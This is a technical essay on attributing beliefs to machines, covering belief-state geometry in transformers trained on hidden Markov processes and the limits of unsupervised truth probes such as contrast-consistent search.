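The hidden variable may also change over time. Suppose the analyst interprets the machine as believing that each input is drawn without replacement from a bag that started with ten "heads" balls and ten "tails" balls. The state $(3, 1)$ then means that seven "heads" balls and nine "tails" balls remain. This interpretation is also consistent, provided the analyst assigns some fixed belief to the states the machine reaches once the bag is empty or an impossible ball has appeared.

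| Assumed world | Chance of heads at the start | After three heads and one tail |
|---|---|---|
| Coin of unknown bias, $a=b=1$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Coin of unknown bias, $a=b=10$ | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Coin of unknown bias, $a=1$, $b=9$ | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| One of two biased coins | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Bag of twenty balls | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Two of the five analyses disagree with the first row, used as the reference, about whether the machine now believes heads are more likely than tails, so the rate of change $r$ is 40%. This figure depends on which rows are listed. Among the Beta priors, the claim that the machine believes heads are more likely holds whenever $b < a + 2$, and whether that covers most of the defensible priors is a matter of opinion. The analyses even differ on the direction of learning, since under the bag interpretation each head makes another head less likely. Examining the counters more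 closely won't resolve these disagreements, because all five interpretations agree about every move the machine makes.

### Adding bets

People's bets are evidence of their degrees of belief, so suppose the machine also displays the highest price it will pay for a ticket that pays one dollar if the next toss is heads. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend interpretation maps to machines that act. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't fully observe the state of the world.) The analyst now attributes a goal as well as a belief, and the machine's actions must be the best ones given both, judged by the attributed model of the world, which may be wrong.

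If the machine's aim is to make as much money as possible on average, the displayed price is its probability of heads. Assuming a Beta prior, two prices are then enough to find it. Let $p_0$ be the price before any toss and $p_1$ the price after a single head:

$$p_0 = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad p_1 = \frac{a+1}{a+b+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a+b = \frac{1-p_1}{p_1-p_0}.$$

Prices of 1/2 and 11/21 give $a+b=20$, so $a=b=10$. Any other prior over $q$ with the same mean and variance would produce the same two prices, but the two priors would usually give different prices in later states. The bag of balls is already ruled out, because it implies that the price should fall after a head.

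However, all of this depends on the assumed aim. Suppose another analyst says that the machine aims to buy a ticket whenever the price is at most $(10+h)/(20+h+t)$. The machine achieves this aim perfectly whatever it believes about the coin, so $a=b=1$ is possible again. The aim is contrived, but the analyst can't rule it out from the machine's behaviour. To narrow down the prior, the analyst must first restrict the possible aims on grounds other than behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein question this step when they doubt that a language model cares about a dollar.

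In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system can be interpreted as ideally pursuing some goal given some beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. Usually there are many such interpretations, which they consider a strength of their approach. In their framework, even how beliefs change depends on the goal. The system tries to succeed at least once and may never learn whether it has. Nothing it does after a success matters, so it should act as if it hasn't succeeded yet. Its beliefs can therefore update on both its inputs and the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues show that the same behaviour also fits a different goal, paired with beliefs that update on the inputs alone.

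### The case that the observer chooses

In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to model it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a related result in which an observer attributes the model. For example, a thermostat might have to keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. If it can succeed, there is a set $R$ of pairs, each made up of a thermostat state and a room state. Every pair in $R$ has an acceptable temperature and is always followed by another pair in $R$. When the thermostat is in state $x$, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $x$. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, but they update consistently.

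The theorem covers every successful regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, and the paper calls this interpretation trivial. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) found that controllers with internal models, in the control-theory sense, can also be interpreted as updating beliefs, but in a simplistic way that makes no real use of the input. A consistent interpretation is therefore weak evidence that a system has beliefs in any interesting sense.

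One thermostat can also have many sets $R$, each giving different beliefs. The observer also has to decide what counts as the agent and what it is trying to do. The 2025 paper concludes that the choice of interpretation map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself", but that the patterns in a system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real. It suggests removing the observer either by studying every possible choice together, which resembles a multiverse analysis, or by scoring the choices numerically.

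This conclusion depends on the premise that only consistency with the system's dynamics and with an aim the observer has picked could make one interpretation correct. The 2025 paper allows that a designer's intention might also do so, but treats this as a question about something external to the system. The intention is external, but the observer doesn't choose it either. The counting machine shows that its internal dynamics don't determine the prior, but not that the observer does.

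### The case for intrinsic structure

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, defend the view that some computational structure belongs to a system regardless of who observes it. Their subject is consciousness, but the argument applies to belief too. They reply to critics who point out that the same sequence of voltages could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or for stock prices. Ma and Kanai agree that such labels are arbitrary, but whether a voltage opens a gate in a circuit doesn't depend on its label.

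Ma and Kanai propose two criteria for intrinsic structure. First, it must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables without changing the dynamics. Second, it must consist of variables that constrain one another, and it must make a difference to how the system responds to interventions. They accept that a researcher first has to choose the system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider. But they argue that experiments can show these choices to be wrong by contradicting the predictions they lead to, whereas a new label adds no predictions to test.

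This defence of a belief attribution also requires that the system's causal organisation determine what it believes once those choices are in place. For the counting machine without a display, it doesn't. If an experimenter sets the counters to $(5, 2)$ by hand and sends in a head, the machine will move to $(6, 2)$ under every interpretation in the table. No intervention on the machine distinguishes $a=b=1$ from $a=b=10$. By Ma and Kanai's standard, the counts are intrinsic to the machine but the 0.67 isn't. They would probably agree, because they say that a description in terms of beliefs passes their first criterion only if the system's own dynamics fix it. They say it is an open question whether any system built on active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as Bayesian inference, meets this condition.

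The display helps only partly. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes how to find structure without labels by treating two states as the same if they would produce the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) groups an agent's histories similarly. The display keeps every pair of counts distinct under this method, since without it the counting machine would have no outputs and all its states would merge into one. The resulting structure doesn't depend on labels, but it is made up of prices, and calling a price a degree of belief still requires an assumption about the machine's aim.

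*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that causal organisation is intrinsic, but argues that Kanai's view has only moved the abstraction from labels to causal structure, since two physically different systems can share the same organisation. This is a more serious problem for a theory of consciousness than for belief attribution, because few people would mind attributing the same beliefs to a mechanical counter and an electronic one with the same organisation.

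A fact from outside the machine could still settle the prior. Suppose an engineer trained a network to predict tosses of coins from a factory whose coin biases follow $\text{Beta}(10, 10)$, and the network ended up with two counters and the price display. Training would have rewarded the network for displaying $(10+h)/(20+h+t)$, which is a good reason to prefer $a=b=10$ and to read the price as a probability. Researchers who train transformers on data from a known hidden process have the same kind of reason for choosing one model of the world over another.

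## Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by small random processes. They calculated what an ideal observer of the same tokens should believe, then looked for those beliefs in the residual stream.

### Updating a belief about a hidden state

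The processes are *hidden Markov models*, which are always in one of several hidden states. At each step, the model emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

The main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

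At first the observer considers all three states equally likely. If the first token is $a$, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the second token is $b$. The observer first allows for a possible move, which gives state 1 a probability of $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.05 = 0.7725$ and each other state 0.11375. Multiplying each of these by the chance that the state would emit $b$ gives

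$$(0.7725 \times 0.075,\; 0.11375 \times 0.85,\; 0.11375 \times 0.075) = (0.0579,\; 0.0967,\; 0.0085).$$

The sum, 0.163, is the probability the observer had assigned to $b$. Dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State 2 is now most likely, but the earlier $a$ is still evidence for state 1.

In general, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $x$. If $\eta$ is the old belief, written as a row, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the new belief is

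$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller triangle near one corner, and the next token maps that smaller triangle in the same way. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern made of ever smaller copies of itself. Shai and colleagues call the arrangement of these points the *belief-state geometry*.

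### The fractal in the residual stream

The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and room for ten tokens. Shai and colleagues ran every possible input through it and fitted a linear regression

$$\eta \approx hW + c$$

from the activations $h$ to the ideal observer's beliefs. This is a linear probe whose labels are probability distributions. In the final layer, it found a plane on which the activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. Measuring after the last normalisation step, which rescales the activations before the output, gave 0.0003, so that choice hardly mattered.

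A regression can sometimes produce a pattern simply because that pattern was its target. To test for this, Shai and colleagues kept the same fractal as the target but assigned its points to the wrong sequences. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. With only 65 coefficients for each hidden state, it could not memorise the shuffled labels of the 88,572 sequences of up to ten tokens. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, the error on the other 80% was about the same as in the original regression. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved.

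These controls don't rule out the possibility that the network represents only the next-token probabilities it was trained to produce. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is $a$ equals $0.11375 + 0.65875\,\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is the belief in state 1, and the other tokens follow the same rule. The belief is therefore a linear function of the three next-token probabilities, so Mess3 can't show that the network represents anything beyond them.

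The RRXOR process can distinguish a network that represents belief states from one that keeps only next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. It has five hidden states, and an observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence began can reach 36 belief states. Once the observer has worked out the position in the cycle, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before the first random bit and before the second. The observer's beliefs at those two points still differ, and the difference matters for predicting later tokens. A network that kept only next-token probabilities would represent both beliefs the same way.

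Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states in the network's representation with the distances between them in the ideal observer's beliefs, and found an $R^2$ of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). For distances between next-token predictions, $R^2$ was only 0.31. However, they found the pattern only when they joined the activations of all layers into one vector, not in any single layer. Their explanation is that the last layer needs only the next-token prediction, so the network can drop other distinctions before that point.

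A researcher who probed one layer at a time would thus have concluded that the network doesn't linearly represent the RRXOR beliefs. Probing all the layers together is defensible, since later positions can draw on every layer. But it gives the regression several times as many coefficients, and RRXOR allows only about a thousand sequences of up to ten tokens. Overfitting is therefore a greater risk than with Mess3, where Shai and colleagues ran their shuffled and held-out controls.

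They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly but doesn't represent the belief-state geometry linearly in its activations. The task therefore doesn't require the linear representation that training produced. If belief is a pattern in behaviour, the trained and hand-set networks have the same beliefs about RRXOR, but a linear probe would find those beliefs only in the trained network. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a belief.

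### Halfway through a layer

Even with Mess3, the result depends on where in a layer the researcher measures. Attention can add up contributions from earlier tokens, but Bayes' theorem requires the effect of each token to depend on the others. In the example above, a first $a$ raises the belief in state 1 from 0.33 to 0.85, while a second would raise it only from 0.85 to 0.97. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what an observer would calculate if each earlier token had to contribute a separate correction, regardless of the rest:

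$$\text{initial belief} + \sum_{s} \big(\text{correction from the token at position } s\big).$$

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and looked at the activations after attention but before the small network that completes the layer. These activations also formed a fractal, but a different one, which closely matched this sum when the chance of emitting the matching token was between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range the match gradually got worse. By the end of the layer, the activations had the ordinary belief-state geometry. They mostly found these patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most and doesn't use beliefs as labels. This makes it less likely that the analysis created the pattern.

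Their theory also predicted how the network would compute the sum. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each other state, a token's influence after $n$ steps should be proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, and the attention weights followed this rule. When $x$ is above 1/3, the influence should alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. A network with one attention head did worse on such data, and adding a second head solved the problem.

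So an analyst who measures halfway through the layer will find a different set of "beliefs", those of an observer who considers each token separately. It would be odd to say that the network holds both sets. The halfway set is better described as a step in calculating the other.

### Three ways to generate a fair coin

All these regressions predict beliefs about the hidden states of a generator that the researchers chose, but the network receives only tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. A fair coin shows why this matters.

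The simplest generator has a single state and emits heads or tails with equal probability. A second has two states, and its state is always the last token it emitted. Its matrices are

$$T^{(H)} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(T)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the observer starts from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the update rule gives $(1, 0)$ after any heads and $(0, 1)$ after any tails. A third generator randomly sets a switch to on or off at every step, but the switch never affects the toss. All three generators give every sequence of $n$ tosses a probability of $2^{-n}$.

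| Assumed generator | Belief after heads | Belief after tails | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Nothing to believe | Nothing to believe | 0.5 |
| State is the last token | Certainly "heads" | Certainly "tails" | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant switch | 50% on | 50% on | 0.5 |

A probe for the second row would succeed, even on an untrained network, because the transformer's vectors for heads and tails differ. A probe for the third row would have no error, since the regression can output 50% whatever the activations are. Neither result would show that the network had learned anything about the coin.

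It makes no difference which generator the engineer used to write the training data, because all three produce the same distribution of sequences and so training can't favour one of them. The engineer's knowledge helps only with facts that affect the tokens. For the counting machine, the factory's distribution of coin biases was such a fact, because it affected how often long runs of heads occurred.

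Simplex, the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, describes a related experiment with 29 coins, whose chances of heads are evenly spaced from 1/30 to 29/30. An observer who knows this, but not which coin is in use, gives heads a probability of 50% at first and 66% after seeing one head. If the coin is fair, this update raises the observer's average loss from 1 bit to 1.07 bits per toss. With more tosses, the loss falls back to 1 bit. Simplex reports that trained networks' predictions also got worse before they got better. So a network can have something to learn about a fair coin if its training data included other coins.

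### What a linear probe cannot decide

Preferring the smallest generator rules out irrelevant switches and other redundant states, as in the fair coin example, but the analyst still has to choose among generators of the same size.

A *linear generator* is a generalization of a hidden Markov model. It uses the same update rule, but its matrices may contain negative numbers, as long as every sequence of tokens gets a valid probability. Its "belief" is a list of numbers that needn't be probabilities, and a fixed column vector replaces $\mathbf{1}$. A linear generator is *minimal* if no other linear generator of the same process has fewer dimensions.

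Let $\eta^{(w)}$ be the belief of a minimal generator with $d$ dimensions after the tokens $w$. The probability it gives to a future sequence $f$ is

$$P(f \mid w) = \eta^{(w)} u^{(f)},$$

where $u^{(f)}$ is a column vector that depends only on $f$. Because the generator is minimal, there are $d$ futures whose vectors are linearly independent. Put these side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, which can then be inverted. Now take any other generator of the same process, with beliefs $\zeta^{(w)}$, and let $V$ be its matrix for the same futures. Both generators must give the same probabilities, so

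$$\eta^{(w)} U = \zeta^{(w)} V, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \eta^{(w)} = \zeta^{(w)}\, V U^{-1}.$$

If the second generator is also minimal, $V$ can be inverted as well. (The beliefs of a minimal generator span all $d$ dimensions, so the table of probabilities has rank $d$, and $V$ can't have a lower rank.) Each set of beliefs is then an invertible linear function of the other. If a probe reads the first set perfectly, with $\eta = hW + c$, then

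$$\zeta = hWUV^{-1} + cUV^{-1}$$

is also a linear probe, and reads the second set perfectly. No linear probe can tell which of them the network "really" has.

For Mess3, next-token probabilities are one such alternative. The belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) about hidden states can be rewritten as the next-token probabilities (0.674, 0.163, 0.163). An analyst can say that the network is 85% confident that the process is in state 1 or 67% confident that the next token is $a$, and the activations support both claims equally.

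The predicted distribution over all futures is the same for every generator of the process. The choice of generator also doesn't affect whether two pasts lead to the same prediction, or whether one prediction is a mixture of two others. It does change the distances and angles between beliefs, and the mean squared error of an imperfect probe. The fractal appears in every minimal generator, but it may be stretched or skewed. An attribution that refers only to predicted tokens therefore doesn't depend on which exact generator the analyst chooses, but "the network believes the process is in state 2" needs a further reason to single out that generator's states.

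### Quantum and post-quantum generators

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested processes whose smallest linear generator is not a hidden Markov model. "Quantum" here describes the generator's mathematics; the data are ordinary tokens, and the networks run on ordinary computers.

Their *Bloch Walk* process has four tokens, 0 to 3. A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate it, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. The state of a qubit is a point in a ball, and this process uses only a flat slice through the centre, a disc with coordinates $b_x$ and $b_z$. The observer's belief starts at the centre, and each token moves it towards one of four points on the edge. With the settings in the experiment, a 0 moves $b_z$ from 0 to 0.27, which raises the chance that the next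 token is also 0 from 25% to 26.9%. The disc has no corners, unlike the Mess3 triangle and the other shapes that contain the beliefs of a finite hidden Markov model, which have finitely many. The *Moon* process has a three-dimensional linear generator, but no finite quantum system can generate it, so physicists would call it post-quantum.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, which read one token at a time and update an internal state. They concatenated the activations of all layers and fitted two regressions, one to the beliefs of the minimal generator and one to those of a third-order classical approximation, which predicts the next token from the last three. The table gives the $R^2$ between the pairwise cosine similarities of the true beliefs and those of the fitted beliefs, for transformers and LSTMs (one of the recurrent kinds).

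| Process | Smallest exact generator | Fit to minimal generator | Fit to third-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Hidden Markov model with three states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Post-quantum, three dimensions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Networks with random weights fitted the minimal beliefs much worse. On the Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs (rounds of training), while the fit to the third-order approximation stayed poor throughout. Simplex writes that networks represent "these post-classical beliefs, and not the classical ones".

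The comparison is too weak for that conclusion. The states of the third-order approximation are the last three tokens, so after three tokens its belief is certain, as in the last-token model of the coin. For the Bloch Walk it has $4^3 = 64$ states, a number Riechers and colleagues chose to match the 64 dimensions of their networks. A linear probe can fit its beliefs only if the network keeps all 64 combinations separately readable. The poor fit shows that the networks don't keep such a record. But the third-order approximation also fits badly for Mess3, which is a classical process, so a bad fit is not evidence that a network uses a nonclassical model.

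The comparison does not include a small hidden Markov model fitted to the Bloch Walk, which would have been a harder test. With five or ten states, such a model could approximate the disc by a polygon, and its predictions might be almost perfect on sequences of eight tokens, the length used in training. If a probe fitted this model's beliefs nearly as well as the qubit's, there would be little evidence that the networks represent the quantum version rather than a classical one.

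Next-token predictions are a problem here as well. For the Bloch Walk,

$$P(0) - P(1) = 0.137\, b_z, \qquad P(2) - P(3) = 0.137\, b_x,$$

so the whole disc can be drawn from the next-token probabilities without mentioning a qubit. A transformer's output scores are a linear function of its final normalised activations, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For the Bloch Walk, this logarithm is proportional to $b_z$ or $b_x$ to within 3%. Any transformer that predicts the next token accurately must therefore contain the disc in an almost linear form. The Moon process also has as many tokens as dimensions, and its next-token probabilities determine the belief.

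The best evidence comes from FRDN, a process that Riechers and colleagues leave to an appendix. It needs a three-level quantum system and has a four-dimensional linear generator, but it has only two tokens. One next-token probability can't determine a point in the generator's four-dimensional space, so a good fit means that the network carries information about later tokens. The paper reports good fits for all four kinds of network.

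The near-perfect cosines add less evidence than they appear to, because Riechers and colleagues calculated them from the regression's output rather than directly from the activations. If a regression predicts the beliefs accurately, the angles between its predictions will be accurate too.

Minimality justifies less than the results suggest. It removes states that make no difference to the tokens, as the fair coin example requires. But by the formula $\eta^{(w)} = \zeta^{(w)} V U^{-1}$, a network whose activations linearly encode the beliefs of any larger exact generator also encodes those of the minimal one, so a good fit to the minimal generator can't show that the network contains nothing more. Minimality also doesn't justify the word "quantum", since three real numbers and some matrix multiplication can replace the qubit. The fits support the claim that the networks carry a compact summary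 of the past, from which all the correct predictions follow.

### Several agents in one stream of tokens

What counts as minimal also depends on the kinds of generator the analyst considers. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained on the combined output of two interacting agents, where each agent's actions are the other's inputs. They proved that if the agents' hidden states start out independent, an ideal observer who sees all the actions can keep a separate belief about each agent.

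If each agent has three hidden states and the second has three possible actions, a joint belief needs up to 26 dimensions, while two separate beliefs need only 10. The separate beliefs don't form a linear generator, because the observer has to multiply numbers from the two to predict the next token. An analyst who looks for the minimal linear generator would therefore usually find the joint belief.

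The networks seem to represent a separate belief about each agent rather than the larger joint belief. Linear probes on the final layer recovered the belief about each agent with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained networks on groups of up to five agents passing messages around a circle. With five agents, joint beliefs can take up to 59,048 dimensions and separate ones up to 40. Capturing 95% of the variation took 124 dimensions for the joint beliefs. In groups of three or more, the number needed for the networks was within one of the number needed for the separate beliefs. This measure could miss information that accounts for little of the variation, so the networks could also carry parts of the joint belief.

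Shai and colleagues left open whether their network used the beliefs they found. Ehrlich and colleagues tested for such use by replacing the part of the activations that represents the belief about one agent with the version that a different sequence of tokens would produce. The network's predictions then moved about 98% of the way from those expected if the edit had no effect to those that Bayes' theorem gives for the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions. This is strong evidence that the network used its beliefs about this pair of agents, though the method did not effectively steer predictions for some other processes.

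The beliefs also depend on what data the network receives. When Ehrlich and colleagues left one agent's actions out of the data, the ideal observer could no longer keep the two beliefs separate and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks also needed more, averaging 27 compared with 16 for networks given the full data.

Finding separate beliefs about two agents in a network doesn't establish that two agents produced the data. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two agents in feedback, even if a single machine generated both streams. They argue that such a description is useful only when the agents are simple enough that it saves dimensions. A process may still have several useful descriptions, with different agents and different beliefs about them, and which one a network will use is an open question.

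## Searching for a model's knowledge without labels

When researchers generate the training data themselves, they can calculate what a network ought to believe. Nobody can do this for a language model trained on ordinary text, so probes for truth usually rely on labels from people, who may be wrong or may not know the answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It looks for a direction in activation space that obeys the same logical rules as truth, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few other features in a network to obey these rules.

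### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher takes a set of yes/no questions $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one twice. The text $x_i^+$ ends with "Yes" and $x_i^-$ ends with "No", so exactly one is true. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the last token of each.

The two sets of activations also differ because one set comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher normalises the sets separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. A linear probe then turns each normalised activation $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a number between 0 and 1,

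$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + c),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any score into that range. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $c$ to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two outputs towards 0. To answer a question, the researcher averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

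However, neither loss determines whether "above 0.5" means yes or no. Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the reading that was more accurate on the test questions. They suggest that conjunctions could settle this without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than either A or B alone.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets. One model had trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 62.8% for asking the models directly, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made half of the answers "yes". A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted answers.

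In another test, wrongly answered questions came before the prompt. They lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8% when it used activations from the encoder, the part of this model that reads the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with activations from the decoder, which produces the answer. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have confused them rather than misled them.

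### Any yes/no feature satisfies both losses

Let $b(q)$ be any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, written as 1 or 0. Suppose a probe outputs $b$ for the "Yes" text and $1-b$ for the "No" text. Then

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[b - (1 - (1 - b))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{b,\, 1-b\}^2 = 0.$$

The second loss is zero because either $b$ or $1-b$ is 0. The probe therefore has a perfect score, but its averaged output is $b$, which only indicates whether the number of words is even.

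In the first theorem of *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that for every function $h$ from questions to $\{0,1\}$, the probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged output is $h(q_i)$.

A probe that uses $\sigma$ never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so their second theorem covers outputs in between. Let $p$ be any probe, $f_p$ its yes/no answers, and $g$ any function from questions to $\{0,1\}$. Define a new probe $p'$ that keeps both outputs of $p$ on questions where $f_p$ and $g$ agree, and replaces each output with 1 minus that output where they disagree. Then $p'$ has the same loss as $p$ and gives the same answers as $g$.

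The second theorem requires a different confidence loss, $\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1-p(x_i^+),\, 1-p(x_i^-)\}^2$. For example, suppose the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, and flipping them gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The new version is 0.01 both times. (The theorem also needs a small exception: if the averaged output is exactly 0.5, flipping doesn't change the answer.)

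Neither theorem restricts what kind of function the probe may be. Farquhar and colleagues note that they prove only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Requiring the probe to be linear may not restrict it much on the training questions. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that researchers often have fewer texts than the activations have dimensions. In that case, if normalisation creates the only linear dependences among the activations, a linear probe can fit any set of answers to the training questions, except all "yes" or all "no", with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. But the probe would do no better than chance on new questions unless it had found something that the network represents. In practice, the outcome therefore depends on which of the network's features training favours.

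### Banana, shed and Alice

To find out, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. In most of the experiments below, they used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points, or seeds.

In the first experiment, the model had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and a clustering algorithm, also mostly detected the word.

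This is surprising, because both texts in a pair end with the same word, and its effect should cancel when one compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by supposing that the network also represents combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". In simplified form, the difference between the two activations in a pair is then

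$$D \pm E \pm T,$$

where $D$ comes from the words "positive" and "negative", $T$ depends on which of them is correct, and $E$ is added for "Banana" and subtracted for "Shed". Normalisation removes $D$, the average difference, but leaves $E$. If $E$ is larger than $T$, an unsupervised method will probably find the word instead of the answer.

The second experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, for example "Alice thinks it is positive." The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the reviews. In a model further trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to have a similar effect. The probes may have found Alice's belief, but Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that the probes only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears in both Alice's opinion and the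 answer being tested.

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying other texts by topic and answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It did not include her opinion on the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, and most of the others gave the right one. The probes used the same network and data and differed only in their seed, which is an analyst choice. If a probe that gives the right answers is the reference, the rate of change $r$ over the seeds is nearly 50%. Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, but the theorems give no reason to think that this probe is the one that detects knowledge.

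Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the third result on three smaller models, where no probe consistently followed Alice. They suspect those models represent her attitude less clearly than Chinchilla does. They also found her stated opinion less distracting than in the original experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding a distraction, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt just asked whether an answer was true or false. Another first gave an instruction to interpret questions literally and not fall for myths, and a third presented this as an instruction to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave lower accuracy than the other two, especially for the simpler methods. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge.

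Laurito and colleagues' results on Mistral-7B, a smaller model, are evidence against the idea that the instructions changed what the network represented as true. Their results on TruthfulQA were too noisy to interpret, but on a similar dataset, CommonClaim, CCS was 66% accurate with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with all three. The answers were thus equally easy to read from the activations each time, and the prompt mainly affected whether CCS found them.

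### Is truth the most prominent feature?

Burns and colleagues also had an empirical reason to expect success, and the theorems don't affect it. If truth is one of the most prominent features in a real network, even a crude search will find it. They took the differences between paired activations and used the direction along which these varied most. This method ignores consistency, yet its accuracy was 70.1%, almost the same as CCS's. CCS also sometimes did well after training on a single pair of texts, and a CCS probe trained on product reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% on other tasks.

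According to this defence, the logic of truth contributes little to the probe's accuracy. Schouten and Bloem confirmed this on Llama-2-7b by training probes with only one of the two losses. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% with both losses, 81% with confidence alone and 60% with consistency alone. The confidence loss favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a probe's outputs are near 0 or 1 only when its scores are large.

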